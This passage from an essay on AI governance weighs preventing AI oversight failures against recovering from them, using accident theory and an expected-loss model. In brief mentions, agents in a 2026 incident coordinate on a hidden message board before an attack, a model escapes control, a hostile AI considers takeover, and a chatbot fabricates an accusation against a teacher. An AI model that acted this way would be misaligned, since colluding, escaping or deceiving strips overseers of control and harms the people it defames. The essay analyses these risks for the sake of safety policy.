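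Perrow also warned that precautions add complexity and may create new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. Recovery measures carry the same risk. An emergency stop, for example, can break, or an intruder can misuse it.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, replied that some hazardous organisations have far fewer accidents than this theory predicts. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants, and their work became known as high-reliability theory. They attributed the good safety records to constant training, learning from experience and a commitment to safety at every level. They also doubted that trial and error suited these organisations, because one bad enough error could end a whole industry.

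The political scientist Scott Sagan then compared the two theories using accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system. *Accidents, Normal* reports that Sagan found high-reliability theory inadequate. Training was ineffective, and people often failed to learn from accidents because groups put their own interests ahead of safety. The article leans towards Perrow's view, and a study of one military system can't establish what other organisations can achieve.

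A good safety record can't settle it either. At the 95 per cent confidence level used for drills, an organisation that has gone 30 years without a catastrophe could still have a nearly 10 per cent chance of one each year. The high-reliability researchers can attribute the record to good management, and Perrow's supporters can say that the accident hasn't happened yet.

OpenAI's July 2026 incident fits parts of both theories. The agents cooperated in ways nobody had planned, as Perrow would expect. But staff had found the agents' message board two weeks before the attack and let the run continue, so better training and clearer rules might have prevented it.

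What people do after a failure can make a great difference, even when the failure is as destructive as a dam's. *Accidents, Normal* reports that 3,000 people died without warning in the disaster at Italy's Vaiont dam, while only a few died when the Teton dam in the United States failed after a few hours' warning. The disasters differed in other ways, so the warning may not explain the whole difference in deaths, but a warning costs much less than a safer dam.

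### Failures that nobody could repair

The best argument for putting prevention first is that some AI failures might be permanent, and a recovery plan would be useless after one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes three such outcomes. Humanity could die out, civilisation could collapse and lose the capacity to rebuild, or people could survive, perhaps in comfort, but permanently lose any meaningful influence over the future.

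The argument applies to fewer failures than it may seem. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that even an unprecedented global disaster doesn't automatically lead to extinction. Anyone who says a failure would be permanent has to explain why intervention, survival and rebuilding would all fail. Gruetzemacher's advance preparations could also make some of the worst failures recoverable, because they rely on physical and mathematical limits that even a superintelligent system couldn't get around.

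Smaller harms can also be irreversible. Suppose a chatbot invents a detailed accusation against a teacher, and thousands of people share it. A court can order a retraction, but many of those people will never see it, and some who do will still believe the accusation.

A regulator could judge harms from an AI system by asking whether they can be repaired, whether they damage trust across many later decisions, and whether they spread faster than corrections. Ordinary product-safety rules are adequate for repairable harm. If the harm is permanent but affects only a few people, the company could be automatically liable for it. If the harm is permanent, damages trust widely, and spreads faster than corrections, penalties come too late, so the regulator should restrict the system's design before release.

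Restoring oversight is still worthwhile after irreversible harm. Nobody can make people forget the story about the teacher, but an overseer who regains the ability to stop the chatbot can prevent more stories like it. When harm is permanent and builds up over time, there is reason to recover faster as well as to spend more on prevention.

### A simple model of the choice

Let *p* be the chance of an oversight failure and *q* the chance of recovering from it. *D* is the loss if recovery succeeds and *U* the loss if it doesn't. Then:

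Expected loss = *p* × (*q* × *D* + (1 − *q*) × *U*)

As an illustration, suppose *p* is 10 per cent, *q* is 50 per cent, *D* is 10 and *U* is 1,000, with losses in millions of dollars.

| Change | *p* | *q* | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 50% | 50.5 |
| Halve the chance of failure | 5% | 50% | 25.3 |
| Improve recovery | 10% | 75% | 25.8 |
| Do both | 5% | 75% | 12.9 |

Prevention and recovery are almost equally valuable here because nearly all the expected loss comes from unrecovered failures. Raising the chance of recovery, *q*, from 50 to 75 per cent halves the chance of not recovering, which reduces the expected loss nearly as much as halving the chance of failure.

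The budget should therefore go first to whichever halving costs less. Suppose the first halving of *p* costs $4 million and the second $8 million, while the first halving of the chance of not recovering costs $2 million and the second $6 million. An overseer that spent $12 million on prevention alone would lower the expected loss to 12.6. If it instead spent $4 million to halve *p* and $8 million to cut the chance of not recovering to a quarter, it would lower the expected loss to 6.7.

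Early improvements are usually the cheapest, so a field that has concentrated on prevention probably still has cheap recovery measures left to try, such as checking the phone numbers in its emergency plans. But the real cost of halving either chance is unknown, so the model doesn't justify any particular split.

### Whether better recovery encourages risk-taking

People may take more risks when they expect someone else to bear part of the loss, which economists call moral hazard. A developer that trusts the emergency plan might test its models less.

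Suppose better recovery raises *q* to 75 per cent, but the confidence it creates also raises *p*. If *p* rises to 12 per cent, the expected loss is 30.9, still well below the original 50.5. The loss returns to 50.5 only when *p* reaches about 19.6 per cent, almost double its original value. Unfounded confidence is much more dangerous. If *p* rises to 12 per cent but *q* is really still 50 per cent, the expected loss is 60.6, higher than with no new plan.

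Some safety nets exist so that people can take more risks. Katzman (1988), reviewing *Searching for Safety*, observes that insurance and corporations limit how much any one person can lose, and that economic development has depended on the additional risks this lets people as a whole take. A hospital that can quickly detect and reverse an AI error might likewise be right to use AI for more tasks. The formula leaves out the benefits of this wider use.

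A company may stop preventing accidents when they no longer reduce its profits, even if they still harm the public. *Accidents, Normal* describes a large reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers) that found it could make more money by trading currency with its premiums than by underwriting carefully. It cut the number of property inspectors and encouraged those who remained to accept riskier properties. Its losses rose, but the trading profits more than covered them, while the public suffered more fires and explosions. This is a single case, and the company changed its behaviour because of trading profits, so it doesn't show what better emergency planning would do.

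Plans can also make a risky activity look acceptable. The sociologist Lee Clarke studied organisations that had to justify risks they had no experience of handling, such as a nuclear meltdown that would require evacuating Long Island. An AI developer could similarly point to an untested plan for dealing with an escaped model.

To reduce moral hazard, a government can keep the developer's share of the cost high even as recovery improves. Suppose a failure costs the developer $20 million if recovery succeeds and $100 million if it doesn't. Raising *q*, the chance that recovery succeeds, from 50 to 75 per cent lowers the developer's average cost per failure from $60 million to $40 million, which cuts its financial incentive to prevent failures by a third. A fixed charge of $20 million per failure would restore the original incentive. But the charge would also give the developer a reason to hide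 failures, so it should be lower for failures the developer reports promptly.

### Where the model misleads

An average value of *q* can hide the failures that matter most. Suppose that one failure in 100 is permanent and costs $1 trillion, while the rest follow the original figures. The expected loss rises from $50.5 million to about $1,050 million, of which permanent failures account for $1,000 million. Improving recovery from ordinary failures saves about $25 million, while halving the chance of permanent ones saves $500 million. Making a tenth of the permanent failures recoverable, as Gruetzemacher hopes to do, would save about $100 million, four times as much as improving ordinary recovery.

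But the formula's result depends almost entirely on the chance and cost assigned to permanent failure. Nobody can measure either, so two careful planners could use the same formula and reach opposite conclusions. It is better to treat permanent failures separately and ask what would make each one impossible or recoverable.

For new kinds of failure, *q* is mostly a guess. If it could be anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent, the expected loss could be anywhere from 80.2 down to 20.8. Drills narrow the range slowly, and only for the kinds of failure they rehearse.

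The chances of preventing a failure and of recovering from one may also depend on the same people. Sienicki and Sienicki analyse prevention and recovery separately, but caution that both may rely on the same institutions and infrastructure. Suppose half of all failures occur while the oversight body is working normally and has a 90 per cent chance of recovering. The other half occur because the body is short of staff or under political pressure, which cuts its chance of recovering to 10 per cent. The true average is 50 per cent, but drills on normal days would produce an estimate of 90 per cent. The body would then expect a loss of 10.9 instead of the correct 50.5.

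When the body judges a budget cut, it should consider whether the cut would weaken both prevention and recovery. If the engineers who test models before release would also investigate a failure, dismissing them makes failure more likely and recovery less likely. A separate recovery team costs more but is more likely to be available when the testing team has failed.

Finally, the formula assumes that a failure starts with an identifiable event, but people could lose control through many small transfers of authority to AI, none of which would trigger a recovery plan. An overseer can deal with this by checking on a fixed schedule, perhaps once a year, whether people can still reverse each transfer.

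### Fewer failures that are harder to survive

A preventive measure can lower the total risk and still make the remaining failures worse. Wildavsky argued that relying heavily on prevention makes significant accidents less likely but makes an unexpected one more likely to be catastrophic. Large organisations concentrate the response and apply it uniformly, so a mistake in it is repeated everywhere. They have also used resources for prevention that they would need for recovery.

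Suppose an AI company invests in prevention and cuts *p*, the chance of a failure, from 10 to 2 per cent. Its staff then get little practice at handling failures, so *q*, the chance of recovering from one, falls from 50 to 20 per cent. The expected loss still drops from 50.5 to 16.0, so the investment was worthwhile, but the average loss per failure rises from 505 to 802. If *p* had fallen only to 7 per cent, with the same fall in *q*, the expected loss would have risen to 56.1.

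Jones and colleagues found a similar link in a mathematical model of systems that absorb disturbances up to a limit and then collapse. If *W* is the largest disturbance the system can absorb, *H* is how far it falls, and *h* is a measure of the system's size, then:

*W* = 2*h*³ and *H* = 3*h*

In this model, doubling the disturbance that the system can absorb therefore makes its fall only about 26 per cent deeper. Nobody has shown that AI systems follow these equations, but the model shows why the likelihood and severity of a failure may be linked.

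Jones and colleagues suggested combining ordinary preventive design, for the parts of a system that people understand well, with occasional small disasters that might keep the system flexible. Unannounced drills and days without AI can let an AI overseer practice without a disaster. A company that has made failures rare should spend some of the savings on these drills and days without AI.

### Which approach is easier to agree on

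Gruetzemacher argues that building resilience is politically easier than slowing AI development, which is contentious. It is also less technically uncertain than solving alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Governments can start strengthening food supplies and power grids now, which would also help in other disasters.

Some of Gruetzemacher's measures would be difficult. Preparing to shut down networks or power in stages would need national-security-level authorisation. Restricting technologies that a hostile AI could misuse, such as equipment for engineering organisms, would be harder politically than improving computer security. Making the worst failures recoverable would also require experts to keep a long list of technical conditions up to date, and Gruetzemacher admits it is unclear which organisation could manage this.

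Critics of resilience can reply that it is easy to agree on because the companies that create the risk have to do so little. A developer can support better generators for hospitals and keep building AI at the same speed. Politicians who have funded a recovery plan may also feel that they have dealt with the problem, and so treat the plan as an excuse to proceed with AI development.

Events in the United States in 2026 give limited support to the claim that recovery measures are easier to pass than preventive ones. By late November, Congress had neither passed the AI Kill Switch bill, which would help contain a failure, nor given officials the power to block unsafe models, a preventive measure. But developers had voluntarily agreed to early government testing, which is also preventive. A measure's political difficulty seems to depend more on whether it lets officials overrule a developer than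 on whether it works before or after a failure.

A crisis can also shift political support from prevention to recovery. Sahoo argues that institutions fund visible emergencies even when they know that preventing a less visible danger would do more good. An overseer may therefore have too little money for recovery before its first serious failure and too little for prevention afterwards, unless recovery and prevention have separate, protected budgets.

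To keep recovery plans from becoming an excuse to relax preventive rules, a government could require outsiders to test a plan before it relaxes any rule because of that plan. If a rule guards against failures that might be permanent, the government should not relax it even if the plan passes.

### Measures that serve both aims

An overseer can avoid part of the dispute by starting with measures that lower the chance of failure and also improve recovery.

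| Measure | How it prevents failures | How it helps recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Records that agents can't alter | Staff can notice misbehaviour early | Investigators can establish what happened |
| Staff who regularly work without AI | They catch mistakes that AI reviewers miss | They can take over the work |
| Narrow permissions and separate networks | Agents have fewer ways to cause harm | The damage spreads less |
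| Delays before irreversible actions | Someone can cancel a harmful action | Less harm remains to repair |
| Unannounced drills | Testers find weak points before an intruder or agent does | Staff practise their roles |
| Tools from several suppliers | A second tool may catch what the first misses | Monitoring continues if one tool fails |

Separate networks also address Perrow's concern, because they loosen the coupling between systems. Sahoo would go further and require people to deliberate over some high-impact decisions even when AI is faster, on the grounds that people lose the capacity to govern if they don't use it. Deliberation would slow those decisions, so it is better suited to deciding whether to license a new class of system than to deciding whether to stop an escaped model.

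Gruetzemacher suggests that good recovery measures might also deter a hostile AI system by making it less certain that a takeover would succeed. Raising *q* would then lower *p*, which is the opposite of moral hazard. The idea is speculative. It assumes that the AI plans strategically, knows about the measures and holds back when it is uncertain, and deterrence would not prevent accidents.

Other measures help one aim but harm the other. A single remote switch for every copy of a model would speed up containment, but anyone who stole its keys could disrupt every hospital that used the model. Requiring all overseers to use the same approved monitoring tool would improve monitoring by the weakest overseers, but one flaw in the tool could cause them all to miss the same problem.

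An overseer with little money can start with the measures in the table, because it doesn't need accurate values of *p* and *q* to know that both should improve. It can then compare the cost of the next improvement in prevention with the cost of the next improvement in recovery. Where a failure could leave nobody able to recover, the overseer should first fund prevention and any preparation that would make recovery possible.
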